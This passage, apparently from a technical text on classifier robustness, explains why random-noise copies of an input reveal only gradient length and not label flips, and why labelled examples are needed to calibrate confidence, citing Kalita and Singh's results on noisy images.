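Whether the copies add information depends on how they differ from the original. Suppose noise $n$ has already changed the margin to $m(x) + g \cdot n$, and the system adds further random noise $n'$. To first order, the copies have margins of

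$$m(x) + g \cdot n + g \cdot n',$$

whose average is the noisy margin that the system already had. The spread of the copies reveals the length of the gradient $g$, but not whether the original noise flipped the label. A blur can reveal this, as Kalita and Singh's results on noisy images suggest, because it removes part of $n$.

Even when disagreement is a useful signal, only labelled examples can show how much a given amount of it should lower the confidence. For example, Kalita and Singh's combination of consistency and confidence helped much less when they fitted it without examples of the same noise.
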